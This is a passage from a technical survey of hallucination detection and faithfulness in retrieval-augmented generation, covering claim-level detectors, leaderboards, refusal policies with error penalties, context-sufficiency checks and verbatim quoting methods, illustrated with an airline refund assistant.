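If a detector only marks a phrase, a reviewer still has to search the documents for whatever the phrase conflicts with. Yu and colleagues' RT4CHART marks the part of the answer at fault, as HaluGate does, but also returns the source sentences behind each verdict. It uses a prompted judge instead of a trained detector.

In their free-trial example, the policy has four sentences: only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension; only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. The tested answer includes the claim that verified new users can get a seven-day extension of the free trial.

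RT4CHART first checks the claim against small overlapping groups of sentences, here two at a time, because a judge can miss a subtle contradiction in a long text. It then combines the results with a fixed rule. If any group contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". If none contradicts it and at least one supports it, the label is "entailed". If no group does either, the label is "not in context". The claim about the extension is labelled "not in context" because no pair of neighbouring sentences contains all the evidence.

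The judge then rechecks the claim with the whole policy in the prompt. It uses the provisional label only as a hint about where to look, and has to extract the evidence again. This time it combines three of the four sentences and changes the label to "entailed". The claim about priority email support stays "not in context", and RT4CHART returns no evidence for it.

On the 408 answers, this procedure had a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718. It caught about three times as many unfaithful answers as LettuceDetect but raised more false alarms. Yu and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from checking each claim separately against small groups of source sentences, while the check against the full text helped only on some data. The method loses the speed that makes detectors attractive, because with five claims and three groups of sentences, the judge has to make 15 local checks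 and five more against the full text. That would be reasonable for auditing stored answers, but probably too slow when a passenger is waiting for a reply.

### Estimating truth instead of support

All these methods flag the sentence about the original card if they work properly, even if the airline does refund the original card. Fadeeva and colleagues, who object to treating true statements as errors, propose a method called FRANQ that estimates whether a claim is true. It appeared in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Faithfulness enters the calculation only as a way to decide which evidence of truth to use:

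*P*(true) = *P*(faithful) × *P*(true | faithful) + (1 − *P*(faithful)) × *P*(true | unfaithful)

AlignScore, a small model trained to compare a claim with a text, estimates the probability that the claim is faithful. For a claim within a long answer, FRANQ then measures the language model's confidence in two ways. If the claim is faithful, FRANQ uses the probability the language model gave to the claim's words with the documents in the prompt. If the claim is unfaithful, it must have come from the language model's training, so FRANQ removes the documents from the prompt and recalculates the probability of the same words. For short answers, FRANQ generates several answers to the same question and measures how much they vary.

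The original-card sentence might have a 0.1 probability of being faithful. If its chance of being true is 0.9 when faithful and 0.8 when unfaithful, FRANQ gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81, and the claim would pass most thresholds. That would be risky for the airline, because the model's confidence reflects only what airlines usually do.

Fadeeva and colleagues use claims already labelled true or false to convert raw confidence scores, which are not probabilities of truth, into ones that are. They fit a curve that never falls as confidence increases. Their main version fits one curve to faithful claims and another to unfaithful ones. A few hundred labelled claims are enough to fit the curves.

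The FRANQ paper tested long answers to 76 questions from four small models. GPT-4o with search labelled the claims, and people then reviewed every claim it called false or unverifiable, because only about 40% of those labels were right. The main version of FRANQ was best at ranking false claims ahead of true ones for two of the four models. For Llama 8B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty did better, scoring 0.102 against 0.081 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A caption in the paper says that a version of FRANQ came first in every setting, but that is not true for Llama 8B.

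On short answers from Llama 3B, FRANQ scored 0.631 and AlignScore scored 0.415, so a faithfulness score alone predicted poorly whether an answer was true. But a method that ignores faithfulness and only measures agreement among repeated answers scored 0.629, so separating faithful from unfaithful claims added very little in this test.

FRANQ helped more when the sources were wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible false facts into half of the retrieved passages, then measured how well each method could discard the wrong answers first, where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random. AlignScore got −0.028, as expected when faithful answers repeat false sources, and FRANQ got 0.478. For this test, FRANQ also used the model's confidence without the documents to judge faithful claims. That confidence alone scored 0.412, so most of the result came from what the model already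 knew.

FRANQ added about 1.7 seconds per answer to the 2.2 seconds needed to write it. It also needs token probabilities, so it can't work with a hosted model that doesn't return them.

### Rules for numbers, dates and names

Some checks need no model. A short program can list every number, date and name in an answer and flag those that don't appear in the source. It uses almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and can identify the exact item at fault. It would catch 1950 and 500 metres in the Eiffel Tower example, and "You have 30 days" in a reply about refunds.

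However, the full refund answer would pass, because its numbers, 90 and two, both appear in the passage, and neither the promise about payment nor the sentence about the card adds a new number or name. Such a rule would also miss a number from the passage attached to the wrong thing, such as a claim that refunds arrive within 90 days.

False alarms come from differences in wording. "14 days" doesn't match "two weeks" unless the program converts one into the other, and "the EU" doesn't match "the European Union" without a list of equivalent names. A correct total that the model calculated from two figures in the source would also fail. Developers can add rules for all these cases, but each rule needs testing.

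Gupta and colleagues use rules differently, to mark answers to a fixed set of test questions. They chose rules because judges can be biased and hard to interpret. To get full marks, an answer must include every expected value and at least half of the expected concepts, with no contradiction. Their scorer matches only the wordings they anticipated, and a later correction to the rules changed the marks of two Gemini answers. Because someone has to write the expected values in advance, this kind of scorer can test a system but can't check answers to questions nobody foresaw.

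### What Vectara's leaderboard counts

Detectors take little enough compute to compare dozens of models on thousands of documents. Vectara does this with a private collection of articles. Each model summarises every article, and HHEM scores each summary against its source article. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one wrong sentence can count as much as a summary with ten.

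The task is to summarise a passage, which is narrower than answering questions. The prompt requires the model to use only the passage, make no inferences and keep the summary within 20% of the original length. If the passage is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying it can't summarise the text.

Such refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so Vectara also reports an answer rate, the percentage of articles that the model summarised. Suppose a model would summarise 100 articles and get ten wrong by adding unfaithful content, including eight of the 20 hardest. If it declined those 20, its hallucination rate would fall from 10% to 2.5% (2 of 80) without any improvement in its summaries, but its answer rate would fall to 80%. Vectara's chart of the top 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

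In November 2025 Vectara replaced the articles because the leading models' scores had bunched together near the top. The collection grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, about half of them complex texts such as technical manuals, and the longest now have 32,000 tokens. Hallucination rates rose sharply. The new material explains at least part of the increase, since Vectara found higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and rates generally rose with length. Longer articles also allow longer summaries. If each statement had a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten statements would contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with 30 statements about 26% of the time.

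Besides changing the articles, Vectara rewrote the prompt and may have changed the scorer. The page for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed HHEM-2.1 as the scorer in August 2025, while the later model page lists HHEM-2.3. A model's hallucination rate could therefore have risen between the two rankings without the model becoming less faithful.

At the November 2025 launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, with models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM close behind. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced many of these, so the list is a poor guide to what to use now. But it shows that more capable models, and models that reason at length before answering, don't always write more faithful summaries than small, cheap ones.

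The reported percentages depend on how many errors HHEM, Vectara's scorer, catches. If it missed the same share of errors here as it did among the 408 answers, a reported rate of 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 12%. No result shows that its recall is the same on these summaries. The rates are safer for comparing models than for estimating how often a user will meet an error, though even the comparison assumes that HHEM misses a similar share of each model's errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper about Vectara's own rankings, cites the limits of existing detection methods as the reason for adding FaithJudge, a judge that works from examples marked by people.

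### Rankings that ask for more than a faithful summary

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, gives a model a long document and a request, such as to answer a question about it or summarise it. Judges first decide whether the response adequately addresses the request, and fail it if it doesn't, however faithful it is. They then check whether the document supports the remaining responses. At launch, DeepMind averaged the scores of judges from three companies to reduce the effect of a judge's preference for its own company's style.

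The usefulness check makes it harder for a model to score well by being cautious. If a passenger asks how long she has to request a refund and the model replies "Vouchers cannot be refunded", the reply could get a perfect score for faithfulness alone, but FACTS Grounding would fail it because it doesn't answer her question. On Vectara's leaderboard, a short, vague summary can pass if it contains nothing unsupported, and the hallucination rate excludes refusals.

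The two approaches give the same ranking for some pairs of models but not others. In Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3*, HHEM gave R1, a reasoning model, about four times the hallucination rate of V3, and the FACTS judging method also found R1 worse. HHEM found slightly more hallucination in OpenAI's o1 than in GPT-4o, but the FACTS method did not. Vectara suggests that HHEM may be better at catching hallucinations, though it says the question needs more work. The small difference could equally be an error by HHEM.

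HalluHard continues a conversation over several turns and checks whether the sources a model cites support what it says. A model can fail by choosing a bad source, misreporting a good one, or relying on a mistake it made earlier in the conversation. Only misreporting can occur when a model summarises a single supplied article, so a model that copies cautiously from a given text may do well on Vectara's leaderboard and badly on HalluHard. FACTS Grounding is probably the closest of the three to the airline's case, since the airline's assistant works from the airline's own pages. But FACTS Grounding supplies the document, so it can't show what the assistant does when the search returns the wrong page.

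## The case for refusing when the documents do not suffice

A passenger asks the airline's assistant where her refund will go, but the refund page doesn't give a destination. The assistant can guess or decline to answer. If it names a destination, the answer is unfaithful to the page, and even a perfect detector could only reject it.

Those who favour refusing point out that the airline offered an assistant that answers from the airline's own pages. "Our refund page doesn't cover that" is an honest reply from such a system, and it lets the passenger know to ask elsewhere. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) take a strict version of this view in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, where every claim must come from the documents and the model should refuse when they don't suffice, even if it knows the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) are less strict in *Sufficient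 Context*. Their ideal model answers whenever the documents and its own knowledge together are enough, and refuses otherwise.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Models often guess instead of refusing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three wrong dates. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, not a statement unsupported by the documents.

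Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by declining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, declining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge rate answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may place a refusal below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

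Suppose two models know the same facts, but one declines when unsure and the other guesses. The one that guesses will score higher on almost every test, so developers who choose models by score will keep it. The scoring advantage follows from arithmetic, but it is harder to establish that this is why today's models guess, because that depends on how much weight developers give to such scores. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

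Even with retrieval, a test that grades answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing when the search returns nothing useful. Some faithfulness scores, such as the one in Langfuse's sample code, have the opposite flaw of rewarding refusals.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and a refusal scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). Answering is at least as good as refusing when

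*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *k*) ≥ *k*, and so

*p* ≥ *k* / (*k* + 1)

Perhaps the assistant's guess that refunds go to the original card has an 80% chance of being true. Whether to offer it depends on the penalty:

| Penalty *k* | Answer if *p* is at least | Expected score when *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 |

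Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse, choosing a confidence target *t* first and then setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). (For a target of 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) They want the target written into the instructions of ordinary tests, much as some school exams include a notice that wrong answers lose marks. A single model can then do best at every target by adjusting when it answers, whereas a model that isn't given the target has to settle on one level of caution, which will suit some penalties and not others.

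The rule also works for faithfulness, but *p* is then the probability that the source supports the answer. The chance that refunds go to the original card may be 0.8, while the chance that the refund page supports that claim is close to 0. If only supported answers earn the point, the assistant should decline even at *k* = 1. Much of the disagreement between the strict and the milder view of refusal is therefore about whether a true but unsupported answer should earn the point.

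In either case the system needs a good estimate of *p*. Suppose it reports 0.9 for answers that are right only 70% of the time. At *k* = 4 it will answer, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8, and lose half a point per answer on average (0.7 − 4 × 0.3). Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

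### What counts as enough

For an assistant that must rely on its documents, the most obvious guide to *p* is whether the documents contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* defines a set of passages as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. An answer is plausible if it is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

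The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can apply it to a live question. For the same reason, passages can be sufficient but wrong, as an outdated voucher page would be.

An answer may combine facts from several passages, but the links between them have to be in the text. Knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't show where Bob was born, unless the passages add that all her children were born there too. The text also has to resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does. Passages that contradict each other or are inconclusive are insufficient.

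Joren and colleagues had people judge whether the passages sufficed to answer the question in 115 question-and-passage pairs from standard question sets. They then compared several automatic raters with these human labels. The best was Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, which agreed with the labels 93% of the time. Its prompt instructed the model to list the questions it would need to settle, answer them, and then give a verdict of 1 or 0. Checking whether the passages contained the known correct answer agreed with the labels 81% of the time, but a live system doesn't have the correct answer to look for.

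People had labelled the passages insufficient in 52 of the 115 cases. On these, five models did as follows:

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

All five date from 2024 and have long since been replaced. With 52 questions, each question is worth about two percentage points. The prompt may also have caused some of the wrong answers. The version printed for the study's main experiments included an instruction to answer accurately and concisely from the search results, but no mention of declining.

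Passages that don't contain the answer may make a model more likely to answer wrongly. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. They suggest that any added text makes a model more confident. The comparison may overstate the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may be harder.

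### Coverage and selective accuracy

A system that may refuse should be scored on both coverage, the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. If the airline's assistant answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 of them right, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 90%. Neither figure means much without the other, and the same is true of the hallucination rate and the answer rate on Vectara's leaderboard.

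To raise selective accuracy at any given coverage, Joren and colleagues combined a yes-or-no label for sufficient context with the model's confidence in its own answer. The label came from FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper rater than Gemini. To measure confidence, they asked the commercial models for their two most likely answers with a probability for each. For the open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were right. A logistic regression, which turns the two signals into a probability, then predicted whether the answer would be wrong. The system refused when the resulting score was below a threshold that the developer could adjust.

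The combination did at least as well as confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, selective accuracy rose by over 5% at about 70% coverage. Gemma gained over 10% on the same questions when the threshold was strict. On MuSiQue, where each question requires two to four linked facts, the label didn't help Gemma, because it got only 18.4% of the questions right and its low confidence already identified most of the failures.

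### Refusing before the model writes

A sufficiency check like this needs only the question and the passages, so it can run before the model starts its answer. Many developers would rather use the similarity score they already have from the search, and refuse when even the best passage scores low.

That score measures whether a passage and a question are about the same things. For example, "Most refunds are paid within two weeks" is close in meaning to "Where will my refund go?" but doesn't answer it. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on why 404 errors occur is highly relevant to that question but useless for answering it. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page, but a semantic search always returns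 its top passages, whether or not they contain the answer.

An essential passage can also score low. Chen and colleagues give the example "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" To answer it, a system needs one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that gives his year of birth, and the second passage never mentions the film.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a crude measure of similarity, the share of a question's words that appear in a passage, can identify which of two questions the passage answers. When the unanswerable question was on an unrelated subject, the answerable one scored higher 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable question about the same passage, the figure fell to 57.3%, where chance is 50%. A similarity threshold will therefore stop off-topic questions, such as a request to the airline for a soup recipe, but not on-topic questions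 that the documents don't answer, such as where a passenger's refund will go.

Their own scorer, RINSE, adds up three checks: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them sufficient when it reads them together. Across six datasets, RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a large commercial model that they asked directly and 72.1% for UPR, which scores relevance. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds, less than any of the 12 models in their tests needed to write a short answer. On its weakest dataset, it got nearly one pair in three wrong.

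Checking whether the passages are sufficient cannot catch errors the model makes when it answers from them. On the 63 human-labelled questions whose passages were sufficient, the models Joren and colleagues tested answered between 3.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 25.4% (Gemma) incorrectly. "It will be paid within two weeks" is this kind of error, because the prompt contained the right sentence.

A yes-or-no label is also too coarse for that sentence. This passenger can't learn from the page when her money will arrive, only that most refunds take no more than two weeks, and an assistant that refused to pass this on would be less helpful than the page. *CLADE* (2026) deals with such passages, which narrow an answer without settling it. Joren and colleagues class them as insufficient.

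### Refusing while the model writes

The model can decide for itself whether to refuse. It can use the question, the passages and everything it learned in training, and it can decline one part of a question while answering another, an ability that *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests separately. The simplest method is to instruct the model to say when the documents don't contain the answer, but this is unreliable on its own. Chen and colleagues gave 12 open models such an instruction, and the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Misleading context is a further weakness, according to the title of *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026).

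Song and colleagues built a method called Trust-Align, which trains models to refuse unanswerable questions. It uses about 19,000 examples, each with a question, some documents, a preferred response and a worse one. They counted a question as answerable if the documents entailed at least one of the known correct claims. For unanswerable questions, they chose documents that resembled the right ones but lacked the answer. There, the preferred response was a refusal and the worse one was an answer that a model had given. Training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the worse one.

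Song and colleagues got Llama 3 8B to refuse questions by including unanswerable ones in its training data. When they left those out, the trained model answered all 948 questions in the ASQA test set, although the documents contained answers to only 610. When they included them, it answered 56% of the set.

Llama 3.2 3B shows both the gain and the cost. The published rates imply the following counts for Trust-Align and for FRONT, a rival method that trains models to cite their sources but not to refuse:

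| Questions answered | FRONT | Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Documents suffice (610) | 602 | 543 |
| Documents do not suffice (338) | 301 | 195 |

Trust-Align prevented 106 answers that the documents couldn't support, but also lost 59 that the documents could support. The trained model still answered more than half of the questions it should have refused. These are small models from 2024, and the two methods differ in more than how they treat refusals.

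Joren and colleagues tried a simpler method without success. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, with the answer changed to "I don't know" in a fifth of them. On MuSiQue, the model's refusals fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% or less, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Training only on ordinary answers eliminated refusals, so the altered examples had a small effect. The method may have failed because it lacked the bad answer that Trust-Align shows the model next to the refusal, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

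Chen and colleagues object to trained refusal in general. They argue that because its rewards depend on whether answers are correct, a model learns which questions it can answer from memory, regardless of the passages. This criticism doesn't seem to apply to Trust-Align, where the documents determine when a refusal is correct. It also fits poorly with *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a model for judging whether the evidence suffices and extracting it before answering or declining. The practical objections are stronger. Developers have to repeat the training for every new model, can't fully control it for a model they only rent, and may lose its effect when they later train the model for something else.

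Waiting for better models may not help much. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested over 30 models and found that neither greater size nor longer reasoning improved refusals. They concluded, however, that training can improve them.

### Refusing after the answer exists

The methods of the last two sections can serve as a gate, a check that lets an answer through or stops it. If an answer's faithfulness score fell below the threshold, the system would refuse instead. Because the gate checks the finished answer, it can catch the sentence about the original card, which no earlier check could have detected. However, the system refuses only after it has generated a complete answer that nobody reads, and the user has to wait for it.

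A developer can't tell from a low faithfulness score whether the documents lacked the answer or the model misread them, and so whether to search again or regenerate the answer. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that examine a generated answer, using questions about invented news stories that could not be answered from memory. The methods ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence between 50.3% and 52.0% of the time, barely more often than chance. Many faithfulness scores also ignore the question, so an irrelevant answer can pass.

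Refusing the whole answer also discards its supported claims. The refund answer had two supported claims out of four, and at a threshold of 0.7 the passenger would get neither. *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SynCheck, a monitor that checks each sentence as the model finishes it. SynCheck uses four kinds of signal: the probability the model assigned to its own words, how uncertain it was between alternatives, how much its predictions change when the documents are removed, and whether an entailment model classifies the sentence as supported by the documents. The last signal is meant to catch confident misreadings, which have little effect on the other three. Given one faithful and one unfaithful sentence, SynCheck scores the faithful one higher about 85% of the time.

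When a sentence scores too low, the system keeps the text before it and tries other continuations. Wu and colleagues report answers that were both about 10% more faithful and more informative than those from a system that refused outright. But the method needs access to the model's internal values, which companies that host models rarely provide in full.

### The answers that refusal loses

Every rule for refusing will block some correct answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that could answer from memory which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, but replied "Not enough information" when given retrieved passages and told to use only those. Given true but off-topic passages, it declined in all 147 runs. Over the whole test, it was about six points more accurate with no documents than with properly retrieved ones, although the two conditions necessarily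 used different instructions and the questions were about well-known people and things.

Joren and colleagues found the same loss on a larger scale. On three standard question sets, leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, and in others the passages supplied a fact the model lacked and its training covered the rest. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against refusing whenever the context is insufficient, and use the sufficiency label as only one of two signals.

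In *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that a system refuse only when neither the documents nor the model's own knowledge can be trusted. If the documents are wrong and the model's own knowledge is right, the system should answer from that knowledge. Their method was 5% to 15% more accurate than its rivals, but they tested it on multiple-choice questions for which they had written out the model's "own knowledge" as a text, whereas a real system has to work out what that knowledge is. The policy also suits a general assistant better than the airline's, where it would bring back the sentence about the original card.

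A system can also search again before refusing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that uses a sufficiency check this way. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies, and the first search finds nothing about allergies. The check identifies what is missing, and the system searches again for words such as "rashes". Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than standard RAG on factual questions. That figure is for the whole product, which also plans and rewrites queries, so the contribution of the check is unknown. If the records contain nothing about allergies, the system still has to decide when to stop searching and say that the information is missing.

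Refusing will still lose some correct answers, and the penalty *k* lets us weigh that loss. For example, the airline's assistant might answer all of 100 questions and get 80 right, while a cautious version answers 70 and gets 62 right. The cautious version gives up 18 correct answers to avoid 12 wrong ones.

| Penalty *k* | Answers everything | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 62 |
| 1 | 60 | 54 |
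| 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 9 | −100 | −10 |

The cautious version is better once *k* exceeds 18/12, or 1.5. At *k* = 9 both versions do worse than a system that refuses every question, so the airline would need a stricter threshold or a better model. By the same calculation for Llama 3.2 3B, counting an unsupported answer as wrong, Trust-Align is better than FRONT once *k* exceeds 59/106, or about 0.56. The true figure is lower if some of the 59 lost answers would have been wrong.

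Choosing *k* is a judgment about harm, and Kalai and colleagues concede that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical for general tests, because the harm differs between uses and users. An airline can choose *k* more easily because it knows roughly what a false promise about a refund costs. Refusals also cost it something, because the passenger may phone instead. If a refusal loses *r* points rather than 0, the assistant should answer when *p* ≥ (*k* − *r*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4 and *r* = 0.5, the confidence needed to answer falls from 80% to 70%.

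## The case for quotations and fixed answers in place of generated text

A refusal protects the passenger from a false promise, but it can withhold useful information, such as the page's sentence about how long most refunds take. If the assistant shows her that sentence unchanged, there is no risk of a model dropping the word "most" while rewording it.

Drawing on work at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, Yeung argues in *Deterministic Quoting* that a language model may alter any text that passes through it. The only way to be sure that a quotation is intact is therefore to have ordinary software fetch it from the source after the model has finished. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add a reason from aircraft maintenance, where mechanics must follow approved manuals strictly and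 even an accurate paraphrase may not count as compliance.

*Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025), an article from the makers of one quoting system, adds that errors accumulate when a system calls a model several times. If each of eight calls has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and the errors are independent, at least one error occurs 57% of the time. But quoting the source removes errors only from the final wording, so if an earlier call searched for the wrong thing, the system will still quote the wrong passage.

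### Four kinds of fixed text

If the passenger asks where the airline will pay her refund, each kind of fixed text gives her a different reply:

| Form | What she might read | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Set refusal | We couldn't find that in our help pages. | The search may have missed a page that covers it. |
| Quotation | "Most refunds are paid within two weeks." (Refund page) | It doesn't answer her question. |
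| Filled template | Your refund will go to: card ending 4417. | The booking record may be out of date. |
| Approved answer | We pay refunds to the card you used to book. | The rule may have changed, or she may have paid another way. |

The template and the approved answer can say where a refund will go because they draw on the booking record and on staff who know the rule. Quoting or checking the refund page can't supply a fact that isn't on it. The template also needs a refusal for bookings with no payment method on record, or the passenger will read "Your refund will go to:" followed by nothing.

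The wording of a fixed refusal also affects whether it is true. "Our pages don't cover that" is a claim about every page on the site, so it is false if the search missed the right one, while "We couldn't find that" is still true.

The difficulty with approved answers is choosing the right one. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* describes a method for choosing templates that would also work for whole answers. Developers store a few example questions with each template, and an embedding model turns them into vectors. The software then picks the template whose examples are closest to the user's question, without calling a language model. But closeness in meaning is as unreliable here as it was for deciding whether a passage answers a question. "Where will my refund go?" is very close to "Where is my refund?", which a passenger would ask about a late payment. The airline would also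 need to set a minimum similarity, because otherwise even a question about lost luggage would get the nearest approved answer.

### Letting the model choose the text but not write it

Fixed refusals and approved answers cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Quotation can handle unexpected questions if the system can find the right words in its documents. Most quoting systems use a model to find them.

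A system can keep the model from altering the source's words by having it return their position instead. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) number the lines of a hospital guideline and ask a model which lines answer a doctor's question. The model returns a range such as "12-18", and ordinary code prints those lines. If the airline numbered the three sentences on its refund page, the model could answer a question about timing with "2", and the passenger would see the original sentence, including the word "most".

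Yeung's method gives every passage a unique reference, such as a document title and section number. The model writes its answer with quotations and their references. The software then uses each reference to look up the original passage and replaces the model's quotation with it. If the model made up a reference, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

Alternatively, the model can copy out the words itself, and code then searches the documents for an exact match. This check is necessary because models told to quote often don't quote exactly. Signé and colleagues tested SEMQA, an earlier method in which the model puts its quotations in brackets. In one answer about a change to the hiring of air traffic controllers, the model bracketed "anyone in the general public", although the phrase was not in the source.

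Exact matching can reject text taken directly from the source. Signé and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small model that only marks where a quotation starts and ends, and 0.6% of its quotations still failed to match. Converting tokens back into text had changed some spaces and punctuation. A developer could make the check ignore such differences, but ignoring punctuation is risky because "1.5 mg" would then match "15 mg".

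KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, an open-source system, lets developers select the text with either a prompted language model or a small trained model. The small model works much like LettuceDetect, also built by KR Labs, but it marks relevant words in the source instead of unsupported words in an answer.

The group tried an early version in ArchEHR-QA 2025, a competition to answer questions from hospital records in at most 75 words. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) describe the system in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*. A language model labelled the relevant sentences in a patient's notes and then wrote a template for the answer, and the software inserted the sentences word for word. The system scored 42.0% overall, against 30.7% for the organisers' baseline, which used a larger model. However, many of the answers exceeded the word limit, so a model had to shorten them, and the final text was not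 always verbatim.

### Restricting the model's next word

Signé and colleagues prevent misquotation while the model is writing. Their method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), lets the model write freely until it produces an opening bracket. Then the model can only copy a continuous passage from the retrieved text, word for word, or close the bracket.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Let *S* be the tokens written since the bracket opened. CHyD finds the set *F* of permitted tokens:

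*F* = {*v* : *S* followed by *v* appears as a continuous stretch of at least one retrieved passage}

It then replaces each token's score *l*(*v*) with

*l*′(*v*) = *l*(*v*) if *v* is in *F* or is the closing bracket, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ gives a probability of zero. For example, if the model has opened a bracket and written "Most refunds are paid within", and the refund page continues with "two", the model can write "two" or close the bracket. It can't write "three", however high a probability it originally gave that word. CHyD finds the permitted tokens with a suffix tree, an index of every point from which the retrieved text can continue. If the model reaches the end of a passage, CHyD closes the bracket itself.

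This guarantee doesn't depend on temperature. Signé and colleagues ran their models at 0.7, so the choice of quotation could change from one run to the next, but the words still had to match the source. They compared CHyD with SEMQA on three small open models, which produced these ranges:

| Questions | Verbatim quotations, SEMQA | Verbatim quotations, CHyD | Seconds per answer, SEMQA | Seconds per answer, CHyD |
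|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, multiple choice | 62.8–96.4% | 98.1–100% | 0.5–0.9 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Medical, long answers | 37.1–79.5% | 99.2–100% | 1.6–2.5 | 6.0–6.6 |
| Aerospace, one passage | 76.3–96.2% | 98.3–100% | 0.6–0.7 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Aerospace, five passages | 74.7–94.1% | 98.6–100% | 0.8–0.9 | 4.2–4.4 |

CHyD falls short of 100% because its guarantee applies only once the constraint is switched on. Models sometimes produce the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token, such as "[S", which CHyD doesn't recognise as the signal to start, so the model writes the quotation unconstrained. Searching for the quoted string afterwards would catch these cases with almost no extra computation.

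The delay seems to depend mainly on the amount of retrieved text. Adding four irrelevant passages to the same aerospace questions made CHyD about five times slower but slowed SEMQA only slightly. Signé and colleagues consider a few extra seconds acceptable for aircraft maintenance. The delay would probably be acceptable for a refund question too, but less so if the system retrieved twenty long passages.

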